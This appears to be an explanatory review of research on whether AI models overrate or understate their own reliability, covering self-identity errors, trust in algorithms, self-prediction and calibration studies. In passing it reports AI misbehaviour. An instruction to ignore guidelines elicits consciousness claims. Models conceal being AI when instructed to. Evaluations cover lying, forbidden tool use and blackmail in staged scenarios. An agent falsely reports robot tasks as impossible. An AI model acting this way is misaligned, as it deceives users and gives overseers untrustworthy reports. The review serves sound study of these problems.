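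The finished assistant's answers still depended heavily on wording. When Šekrst asked "Are you conscious?" in a chat, it said no in 23 of 25 samples. When asked for a one-word answer with no hedging, it said no in 15 and yes in 9. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25, while the version trained only on example dialogues did so in 3 of 25 after the same request. The later stages of training made claims of consciousness rarer after plain questions but far more common after this request. With 25 samples the exact rates are uncertain, but the 95% intervals for this request (57% to 89% for the finished assistant, 4% to 30% for the earlier version) don't overlap.

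Šekrst asked the assistant to write a diary entry as itself, and in 24 of 25 samples it described a human day, with birdsong in the morning or a jog through the park.

The *chat template* had the strongest influence. It is a set of markers, hidden from users, that chat software puts around each message to show whose turn it is. Without the template, the share of continuations in which the finished assistant spoke as an AI fell from 34% to 5%. After plain questions, the share in which it claimed an inner life rose from 8% to 32%, close to the base model's 30%. Plain text is an unusual input for a model trained on chats, so the test doesn't perfectly separate the effects of training and format. But the results suggest that post-training taught the model to speak a certain way in the assistant's turn and left much of the base model's behaviour intact elsewhere.

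Wording also affects what larger models say about themselves. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether 17 text models and 6 speech models would disclose that they were AI, using 3,152 questions from about 750 people in 49 countries. Disclosure depended more on the phrasing of the question and the context of the conversation than on the model. A single instruction to conceal that they were AI brought disclosure below 30% even in the best models.

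### What this means for infallibility claims

If training affects a model's statements about its reliability the way it affects its statements about consciousness, a small set of example dialogues could shape an assistant's self-description more than all the advertising on the web. OLMo 2's training dialogues are public, so a researcher could count "I can make mistakes" and "my answers are always accurate" in them, as Šekrst counted denials of feelings.

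But a model's view of its own consciousness, unlike its confidence, mostly comes up when someone asks, and a developer can supply a standard answer. Confidence shows in the tone of nearly everything the model writes, including tax calculations and diagnoses. A stock disclaimer might change the answer to "Are you ever wrong?" without changing the tone of its other answers. A later section covers comparisons of confidence before and after post-training, which address this more directly.

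The models' size is a bigger problem. Larger models are better at out-of-context reasoning, and Šekrst tested none with more than 1.4 billion parameters. A small model might not apply "AI never errs" to itself even if a large one would.

Šekrst cites a survey by Skylar DeTure that found trained denials of consciousness across 115 models from more than 25 providers. Šekrst also discusses a study in which Hubert Plisiecki and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 206 models and attributed much of the models' self-presentation to post-training. Neither study followed a large model through pretraining, however, so an earlier influence from web text remains possible.

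The experiment without the chat template also leaves room for such an influence. If post-training mainly controls what the assistant says in its own turn, an infallibility claim from pretraining could survive post-training and reappear in contexts the dialogues didn't cover. Testing for this with unfinished sentences would be tricky, though, because a base model that continues "AI never makes" with "mistakes" might only be following a common English phrase, as OLMo 2 did with "access".

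### Models that name another company's assistant

A developer can easily put a model's name into its example dialogues. Many models still give the wrong name, which suggests that those dialogues don't always determine how a model describes itself.

The best-known case is DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT* describes users who asked which model they were talking to and got the answer "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture". The researcher Lucas Beyer asked eight times, and the answer was ChatGPT five times.

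DeepSeek later published details consistent with the mistaken name coming from web text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on a successor to V3, reports that DeepSeek pretrained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models. But some of the web pages contained many answers from those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Although the paper doesn't discuss the mistaken name, it lists "self-cognition", presumably questions about the model itself, among the kinds of fine-tuning data reused from V3. If V3's fine-tuning dialogues did give its name, they were not enough to override what it had learned elsewhere.

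In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves as other models. They describe how Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, seemed to say that OpenAI had developed it, and how Google's Bard, when asked in Chinese, said that it came from Baidu. iFlytek blamed training data it had in common with other developers. Because the confused models' answers differed statistically from those of the models they named, Li and colleagues concluded that the cause was hallucination rather than copying. The comparison is good evidence that the models weren't relabelled copies of ChatGPT, but they could still have been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which would pass on some habits without making the models alike.

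More recent surveys have measured how often models misidentify themselves in reply to simple prompts. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a LessWrong post, covered 102 models. Each received 56 requests, such as "What is your name?" or just "hi", in English and Chinese. Over a third of the models (the post gives the number as both 36 and 38) identified as a different one at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its answers and Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI, in 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only in Chinese, claiming to be ChatGPT in reply to one prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another. The survey used no *system prompt* (hidden instructions that companies often use to tell a chatbot its name) and left out 25 models whose providers inserted one.

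ZenMux's *Data Explorer* has figures for models current in late 2026. ZenMux, which sells access to models, put "Who are you?" to 48 of them in ten languages and collected 50,700 answers. Of these, 84.5% were correct and 8.2% named another company. The rest were refusals or gave no identity. Sixteen models were right every time, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. A few were nearly always wrong:

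| Model | Correct | Most frequent wrong company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.6% | OpenAI, 2.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.4% | OpenAI, 77.1% |
| Tencent Hy3 preview | 32.2% | Anthropic, 29.2% |
| LongCat 2.5 preview | 9.8% | Anthropic, 41.2% |

The two DeepSeek models answered the same question, but one was almost always right and the other almost always wrong. Web text alone doesn't easily explain this difference. Unless their pretraining data differ greatly, the reason probably lies in later training. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) found similar jumps between model versions when they asked indirect questions, such as what a museum label about the model would say. Direct claims to a wrong identity fell from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Krishna and Jain suspect better post-training but didn't test this,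 and they relied on another AI model to judge the answers.

The differences between languages suggest the same thing. In the ZenMux data, Tencent's model was right 98% of the time in simplified Chinese and 1% of the time in French. This may be because the company's example dialogues about the model's identity were mostly in Chinese. In languages with few such examples, the model would then identify itself as whichever assistant appeared most often in its training data. That would fit with Šekrst's finding that trained self-descriptions depend on the format in which a model learned them.

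Leading questions can also lead a model to misidentify itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o became confused about its identity when researchers used it through the API, especially when they asked which version of Claude it was. A model may therefore sometimes give the wrong name because it accepts the premise of the question.

A model that learned the wrong name in training may not have learned it from the open web. Developers sometimes deliberately train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice known as *distillation*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot used fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A model that learned Claude's name from such exchanges would have learned it from selected training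 data, which would fit the pattern in OLMo 2. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer trained on Claude's answers deliberately or collected the transcripts by accident.

When a model gives the wrong name for itself, that is therefore evidence that models can absorb a self-description their developers didn't intend, but weaker evidence that web text is the source. The wrong names also come from text in which an assistant speaks in the first person, unlike advertisements and news stories about AI. A model that learned to call itself ChatGPT from an assistant's transcripts would also have been trained on the disclaimers in them, so it could have become more modest about its abilities.

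## What models say about AI and about themselves when asked

The name a model gives itself has nothing to do with reliability. The infallibility hypothesis requires a model to rate AI as more reliable than it is and then apply that rating to itself. Researchers have looked for both by questioning models and, in some studies, comparing the answers with the models' behaviour. This method can reveal a bias but can't identify the text behind it, because the researchers didn't control what the models were trained on.

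### Trust in algorithms and in human experts

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tests eight models from mid-2024 using two experiments borrowed from research on people, who often distrust algorithms. The models were a smaller and a larger one from each of the GPT, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 families.

In the first experiment, each model rated its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, on 27 tasks such as piloting a plane, diagnosing a disease and recommending music. The prompt named a suitable expert, such as a pilot, but gave no information about how well either performed. All eight models rated the human higher on average, by between 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 31 points (Llama 3 70B). Five models favoured the human on every task, whereas the people in the original experiment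 had done so on 77% of tasks.

A model that had absorbed claims of AI infallibility should have favored the algorithm over the human. Because "algorithm" includes much that nobody would call AI, the researchers also tried "LLM agent", and the gaps grew. With "expert algorithm" the gaps shrank, but the models still trusted the human more. The models of 2024 therefore placed less trust in an algorithm when the prompt described it as something like themselves.

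The second experiment replaced ratings with bets. The prompt listed ten past cases, such as patients who might have heart disease, with a cardiologist's prediction, an algorithm's prediction and the actual outcome for each. The model then had to bet $100 on which of the two would get the next case right. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the human was the better predictor in half the trials. A model that read the records correctly would therefore have bet on the human half the time.

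Most of the eight models preferred the algorithm. Overall, about 70% of bets went to the algorithm on predicting students' performance and whether offenders would reoffend. On heart disease, 53% went to the algorithm and 35% to the cardiologist, and the other answers chose neither. When Bo and colleagues replaced the human with a second algorithm, the models showed no consistent preference, so the original preference probably came from the labels rather than the layout of the prompt.

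In January 2026 they repeated both experiments with six newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. The coefficients of their regressions imply roughly these chances of betting on the better predictor in a typical task:

| | When the human is better | When the algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
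| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller models of 2024 were right less than half the time when the human was better, so miscounting alone doesn't explain their errors. By 2026 the newer models read the records well, and their remaining preference for the algorithm fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The stated preference for humans had largely disappeared too. Five of the six newer models showed no significant gap between their average ratings of humans and algorithms, and GPT-5 rated algorithms higher. All six gave the algorithm the higher rating more often than chance, even where the average ratings were close.

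Bo and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the models' higher ratings of algorithms, better reasoning and training text that has become more favourable to AI, but their experiments can't separate the two. They cite Cheng and colleagues' survey of metaphors as evidence that opinion has changed. In that survey, people's comparisons became warmer but implied less competence, so it is poor support for the claim that newer text led models to rate algorithms as more accurate. Algorithms have also improved since 2024, so the higher ratings may simply be more correct.

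None of these results shows a model claiming that AI is infallible. The strongest evidence of favouritism is that the 2024 models backed an algorithm that had visibly been wrong about half the time. But a model can prefer one predictor to another without treating either as infallible.

### Favouring AI as a field

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found a different kind of favouritism. They asked 11 models for advice on investments, fields of study, careers and startups. The 100 prompts didn't mention AI, and each asked for five ranked recommendations. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place, with an average rank of 1.23 when included. It was in nearly every list about studies and startups but only 41% of those about investments. The researchers call this prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often good advice should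 mention AI.

They then checked the models' salary estimates against official records. They took 1,002 jobs with AI-related titles and 1,002 other jobs from US applications to employ foreign workers, matching them by occupation, state, industry and several other characteristics. The models overestimated the standard pay of the AI jobs by 11% and that of the others by 3.5%.

A further test changed only the job title. For 495 matched pairs of jobs, the researchers gave the models each job's details under both titles. The AI-related title raised the estimated salary by 10.17% on average, but the AI jobs in the records paid only 2.66% more.

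Enthusiasm for technology in general might explain the salary result, so the last experiment compared AI with closely related fields. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials individual programmes awarded each year. They overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by about 28% more than for matched programmes in fields such as computer science and cybersecurity.

This is good evidence that models favour AI as a field, but a field can be attractive even if its products make mistakes. An investor might buy shares in an AI company because demand is growing, and a company might pay engineers well to fix an AI system that keeps failing. Text that links AI with money and opportunity could produce all of these results even if it made no claims about accuracy.

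The title swap shows that mentioning AI can shift a model's numbers more than the facts justify. Researchers could test for belief in AI's reliability in a similar way, by showing a model the same answer to a question, attributed to an AI system in one prompt and to a person in another, and asking for the probability that it is correct. The bets come closest to this test, but they attach the labels to whole records of predictions rather than single answers.

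### Asking models to predict their own behaviour

Questions about algorithms and AI careers don't show whether a model applies its view of AI to itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this by asking models how they would behave and how AI agents in general would behave, then comparing both answers with what the models did.

They used nine evaluations. One measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The other eight measured how often a model:

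- gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed
- chose a wrong answer because it earned more points
- lied under pressure
- used a forbidden tool under pressure
- broke an airline's rules for a persistent customer
- passed that customer on to a human
- treated applicants differently by age, sex or race in decisions such as loans
- resorted to blackmail or similar acts in staged scenarios

Each evaluation covers a range of conditions. In the one about giving up correct answers, each condition is an academic subject. A hypothetical model might give up 10% of its correct answers in history and 40% in law. The researchers measured the rate for each subject, asked the model to predict it, and computed the correlation *r* between predictions and measurements. An *r* of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the behaviour, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it. A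 model that made the same prediction for every condition scored 0, as Llama 3.3 70B did when it predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject.

Six of the twelve model entries were small to medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The essential control was the matching question about "capable AI agents in general". If a model's answers about itself reflect knowledge specific to that model, they should predict its behaviour better than its answers about agents in general.

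| Information in the question | About itself, all nine evaluations | About AI agents in general, all nine | About itself, accuracy only | About AI agents in general, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

When the models were given only a description, their statements about themselves were almost useless as predictions. Giving them the exact items improved these statements, but it improved their answers about AI agents in general just as much. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error.

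Other comparisons support the same conclusion. When models were given the items, the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with a model's behaviour at 0.35, more strongly than the model's own predictions did. Across all pairings of predictions and behaviour, predictions correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at 0.25 with that of other models.

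Models given a record of their own past behaviour still predicted themselves no better than an outside model did. When the prompt included a model's measured rates on other conditions, its predictions reached 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, which was not among the models tested, reached 0.28 with the same records.

A poor result means little if the models all behave alike, since there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliably measured variation was specific to one model:

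model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r_pool were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. The estimated share was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules, so self-knowledge could have improved predictions a lot. Yet with the exact items, the models' predictions about themselves reached only 0.11 on that evaluation. But the models saw only the start of each task, so they also had to predict how a long conversation would go.

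The frontier models did not do detectably better than the smaller ones. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, their correlation for self-reports from a description was 0.02 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a small improvement is still possible.

### Predictions of accuracy

Of the evaluations, accuracy is the closest to infallibility. When given the exact questions, models predicted which subjects they would do well in at 0.43, compared with 0.40 for AI agents in general. Other models' measured accuracy was a much better predictor, at 0.83, so testing other models is a more useful way to find where a model is likely to fail than asking the model itself.

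But largely the same subjects were hard for all the models. The model-specific share was only about 0.04, so even a model with excellent self-knowledge could hardly have beaten the general question. The accuracy result alone is therefore weak evidence that models lack self-knowledge, though it agrees with Moran and Whiting's results.

In another test, six of the models predicted their own and one another's accuracy by subject, with each model identified by name. The average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.16 for predictions about themselves and 0.15 for predictions about the others. All five other models predicted Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy better than it did.

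### A shift in the flattering direction

Correlation doesn't show whether a model's estimates are too high or too low overall, so the researchers also compared their levels.

On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models' estimates for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general when they were given a description of the evaluation, and 9 points lower when they were given the exact items. On accuracy, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were 7 points higher with a description and 2 points higher with the items. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs to be repeated on new data.

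The wording of the question may account for part of the shift. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of individual answers were exactly zero when the question was how often "you" would do something, compared with 49% when it was about AI agents. Blandfort and Pawar observe that "would you" tends to draw a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while the general question draws an estimate of frequency. Training an assistant to behave well could easily produce such statements, even if its training data contained no claims that AI is perfect.

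The shift also doesn't look like an effect of infallibility claims. A model that had learned that AI never errs should give flattering answers about both AI in general and itself. These models instead rated themselves more favourably than AI in general.

### Where a general picture of AI could come from

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models answer questions about themselves mostly from a shared picture of how AI assistants behave. They think this picture comes from text about AI assistants in the pretraining data, and that nothing in pretraining or preference training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

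The infallibility hypothesis depends on models drawing on a general idea of AI when they describe themselves, because an advertisement written in 2024 can't describe a model released in 2026. These results suggest that models mostly lack the detailed knowledge of their own behaviour that could counteract a false general claim.

But the experiments did not trace the shared picture to any text, and it could have other sources. Developers train their assistants in similar ways, sometimes on one another's output, which would make the models describe themselves similarly whatever the web contains. The models may also have based their answers on how hard the questions looked, as in Moran and Whiting's study.

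When the models had only a description to go on, they underestimated the accuracy of AI agents in general by 0.15. This is a further problem for the hypothesis, because if the models had learned their view of AI from claims of infallibility, they should have overestimated it.

### Whether new models understate their abilities

The opposite hypothesis, that models take outdated descriptions of weaker systems as facts about themselves, predicts an estimate that is too low.

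The accuracy estimates partly fit the idea that models rely on old reports when they have no other information. Those reports may include the published scores of earlier models on the same test. Given only a description of the test, the models underestimated their own accuracy by 0.08 and that of AI agents in general by 0.15. When the prompt included the actual questions, they slightly overestimated both, by 0.07 and 0.05. However, training models to be modest would produce much the same pattern, and the phrase "capable AI agents" could include weaker systems than the ones tested.

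#### Estimates of time

Models' estimates of their own speed may be another case. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how long they would need for each of 222 tasks, including programming, web research and exam questions. In separate runs, they timed the models on the same tasks, with no time limit.

| | Forecasts that were too long | Median forecast | Median actual time | Average overestimate |
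|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 times |

People usually make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

A model that learned about working speed from text about human workers would probably estimate that its own tasks take as long as they would take a person. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found something like this in older models. Across 68 short tasks, the median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o, and they often predicted tens of seconds or minutes for tasks they finished in a few seconds. But two small open models, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, underestimated, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time. They presumably also trained on much text about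 how long people take, so such text can't be the whole explanation.

An earlier experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested the human explanation more directly. In 4,100 short sessions, they asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates for the human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Both gave slightly shorter estimates for themselves than for other frontier agents. Fable estimated that one very large task, rewriting the program LuaJIT, would take it 480 minutes and a person 240,000 minutes.

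Both models estimated that they would work faster than people, at least on longer tasks, so they were not simply repeating human working times. They still tended to overestimate their own times. The main exception was OSWorld, a set of tasks done through a computer's graphical interface, where both models rated human experts above AI agents. Older reports of AI struggling with such tasks might explain this, but the comparison was between two estimates, so it doesn't show whether the models were wrong.

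A forecast can also look accurate by luck. In another early experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to predict that rebuilding a program would take about an hour and a half, almost regardless of the program. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked good, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were about four times too long. Anyone who tested only Opus might have concluded that it had self-knowledge.

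Time estimates are a weak test of the opposite hypothesis. Garikaparthi points out that the same code might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer, and the model can't tell from the prompt which one it is running on. Even up-to-date text about AI wouldn't provide that information. A model that overestimates how long a task will take may also still expect to succeed. Barkan and colleagues found that models tend to be too optimistic when they estimate their probability of success.

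#### Denials of ability

Outright denials of an ability are a more direct test, and *Skeptic* (2026) documents a set of them. It audits an AI system that searches for ways to make a robot carry out tasks. In its reports, the system closed several tasks by claiming that a necessary step was impossible. All of these claims were false, since another round of attempts at the same task succeeded at least 90% of the time.

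The causes had little to do with text about AI, and bad reasoning alone can lead a model to underestimate what is possible. In several cases the system had correctly measured something, such as an object moving 1.9 centimetres, but wrongly concluded from it that the task couldn't be done. In others it had measured the wrong object, or had copied the conclusion from a related task without any failed attempt of its own.

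A more everyday example would be a chatbot that has a search tool but tells users it can't look anything up. A model could learn to say this from old web text or from its developer. A disclaimer that was true of an earlier model without tools becomes false if the developer reuses it for a newer model that has them.

Researchers could separate dated text from these other causes by asking models about both long-standing and recent AI abilities. For example, AI has long been good at recognising spam but has only recently become good at completing a day's programming without help. If dated text is responsible, models should understate the recent abilities most, and a model trained on newer text should understate them less. Trained modesty should lower the estimates for both.

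## How models' stated confidence compares with their performance

People usually want to know whether a particular answer is right or whether a model can do a particular job, and they rarely ask it how good it is in general. Researchers have compared models' confidence with their success on specific answers and tasks since the early days of large language models, and the first results were encouraging.

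### Early results from base models

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models. They began with multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability the model gave to each lettered option. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got worse, because the models avoided that option even when it was correct.

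The model first answered a question freely. A second prompt then showed it the question and its answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "(A)". Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be correct than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the same question also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

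The model needed extra training to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question, before proposing an answer. It answered each trivia question 30 times, and the researchers trained it to predict the share of correct answers. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions separated those it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. The AUROC was also high on arithmetic (0.93), but lower on writing Python functions (0.69) and completing stories (0.61). This training hadn't covered these three tasks, and the model's predictions on them were mostly too low.

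The models in this study were therefore not generally overconfident. But people now mostly use post-trained assistants. When Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models that had been through preference training, the models looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted their probabilities. Later studies also tend to ask models to state their confidence as a percentage, and many use tasks that take dozens of steps.

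### Stated percentages on test questions

A model's stated confidence can be almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model tested on 2,487 US medical exam questions reported high confidence whether its answer was right or wrong. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90% for Llama 3.1 70B to 100% for GPT-3.5. The probabilities the models assigned to their answer tokens were also high, but they were more likely to exceed 80% when the answer was correct, so they provided some information about errors that stated confidence did not.

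*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from law school admission tests but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. The only exception was the small Llama 3.1 8B.

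People also tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, a pattern psychologists have long known as the *hard-easy effect*. It can arise because confidence changes too little with difficulty. Suppose a model always states 80% confidence but gets 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right. It is 15 points underconfident on the easy questions and 30 points overconfident on the hard ones, and whether it looks overconfident overall depends on the mix of questions.

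To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues gave the models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the age at which the person would die. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probabilities came from US life tables. The models' stated probability averaged 34.2% for the one-year range, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

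The models' guesses were about equally good, but their confidence varied widely:

| | Average stated confidence | Average actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% |
| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% |

The last four are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Stated confidence correlated with the actual probability at 0.94 across the study's five reasoning models and at 0.48 across the other six. Some models may have seen the life tables in training, which would make this task unusually easy for them to judge. The researchers discarded every question that any model had failed to answer in a usable form, including 54 cases where a model hedged with an answer like "maybe".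 This left only 86 of the 230 logic puzzles, so the 88% and 79% averages describe a selected set of questions.

### Predicting success at programming

Barkan and colleagues gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python programming tasks and asked them, before they attempted each one, whether they could do it. In the prompt, the researchers warned the models that accepting a task and failing would be a very serious mistake.

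Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Llama and GPT models were not reliably less overconfident than weaker ones. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose. Claude models also seemed to get better at predicting which tasks they would solve, though most did this less well than several Llama and GPT models. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction. The results may therefore understate how well those models normally predict their own success.

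#### When failure costs money

In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. It earned $1 for correct code, lost $1 for incorrect code and could decline any offer. Across 512 such sequences, half of the offers were tasks that all the models had solved, and half were tasks that all of them had failed. A model that accepted every offer would break even, and one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

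The models saw the results of their earlier attempts and a note in the prompt that accepting a job and failing was a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline more, and by the fifth offer it accepted about half the time. Its profits rose even though it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, but Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, did worse than all of the Sonnets. After eight offers, every model's average predicted chance of success was still above 50%.

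Barkan and colleagues found that the decisions were nonetheless roughly rational given the models' estimates. If a model's chance of success is p, its expected profit from accepting is:

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = (2p − 1) dollars

If a model estimates its chance of success at 80%, its expected profit by that estimate is 60 cents, so accepting makes sense. If the true chance is 50%, the expected profit is zero, but the mistake is in the estimate, not the decision based on it.

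To check this, the researchers looked for a threshold, a level of confidence above which a model accepted and below which it declined. Such thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions. The models were also risk-averse, meaning that they required better than even odds. The threshold shows by how much, because a rational agent at its threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining:

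p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here w is the money earned so far and u(w) is the value the agent places on it. Suppose a model with no earnings has a threshold of 70%. If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −0.7 / 0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar counts about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. Risk aversion also explains why Claude 3.5 Sonnet could decline so many more offers after only a modest drop in its estimates. Many of those estimates had fallen just below its threshold.

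This result suggests that models act on the confidence they state. That matters for the infallibility hypothesis because if training text raised a model's estimates, the model might also take on more work that it can't do. But the evidence is limited. The researchers fitted each threshold to the decisions it was meant to explain. This showed that the models were consistent, but it didn't test whether their thresholds were sensible. Each model also wrote its estimate and its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen the decision to match the number it had just written.

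#### Confidence during longer tasks

The third experiment used 499 software problems that required many steps, such as reading files, editing code and running commands. Ten OpenAI and Claude models estimated their chance of success after every step. For most models, the estimates didn't improve as the model learned more about each problem, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to.

All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which at first made them better at telling these apart from the problems they would fail. But their confidence also rose slowly on the problems they went on to fail, and late in the task they told the two apart less well than at the start. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better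 than the others, although they had done well on the life-expectancy questions. Judging whether a guess falls within 20 years of the truth may require a different skill from noticing that a repair has gone wrong.

### Asking a second agent

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had one agent try to fix each of 100 harder software problems, while other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. One of these made its estimate before the attempt and could read the code but not run it. Others saw the first part of the attempt, others reviewed the finished repair, and a final group reviewed it with instructions to look for bugs.

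| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the attempt, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the attempt, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Gemini had the largest gap after an ordinary review, with a predicted success rate of 77% and an actual rate of 22%. Across all three models and all methods, 62% of the success estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

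Confidence fell during the attempts, but the size of the drop was a poor guide to whether they succeeded. GPT's and Gemini's estimates dropped about as much on successes as on failures, and Claude's dropped slightly more on successes. This looks like the opposite of the rising confidence that Barkan and colleagues found in the Sonnet models, but the two studies used different models and collected the estimates differently. In Barkan's study, the agent doing the work judged its own progress, whereas here a separate agent read a record of unfinished work, with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion.

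The instruction to look for bugs lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line addition an 85% chance of working. The agent looking for bugs gave it 25% because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and the repair did fail. But GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on good repairs (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points), so the instruction had only made the model more pessimistic. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on bad repairs and 5 on good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Neither difference was statistically significant with only 100 problems.

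The models' confidence only weakly distinguished successes from failures throughout. The AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the attempt and between 0.51 and 0.58 after an ordinary review. All three models did slightly better before seeing the repair. These differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from how hard the problem is.

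A reviewer might also overrate a repair because it came from the same model. The researchers tested this on 25 problems. GPT gave its own repairs an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT had solved more of the problems overall, so both models had some reason to rate GPT's repairs higher. Both were overconfident about each other's repairs as well as their own, so favouritism can't be the main explanation for their overconfidence.

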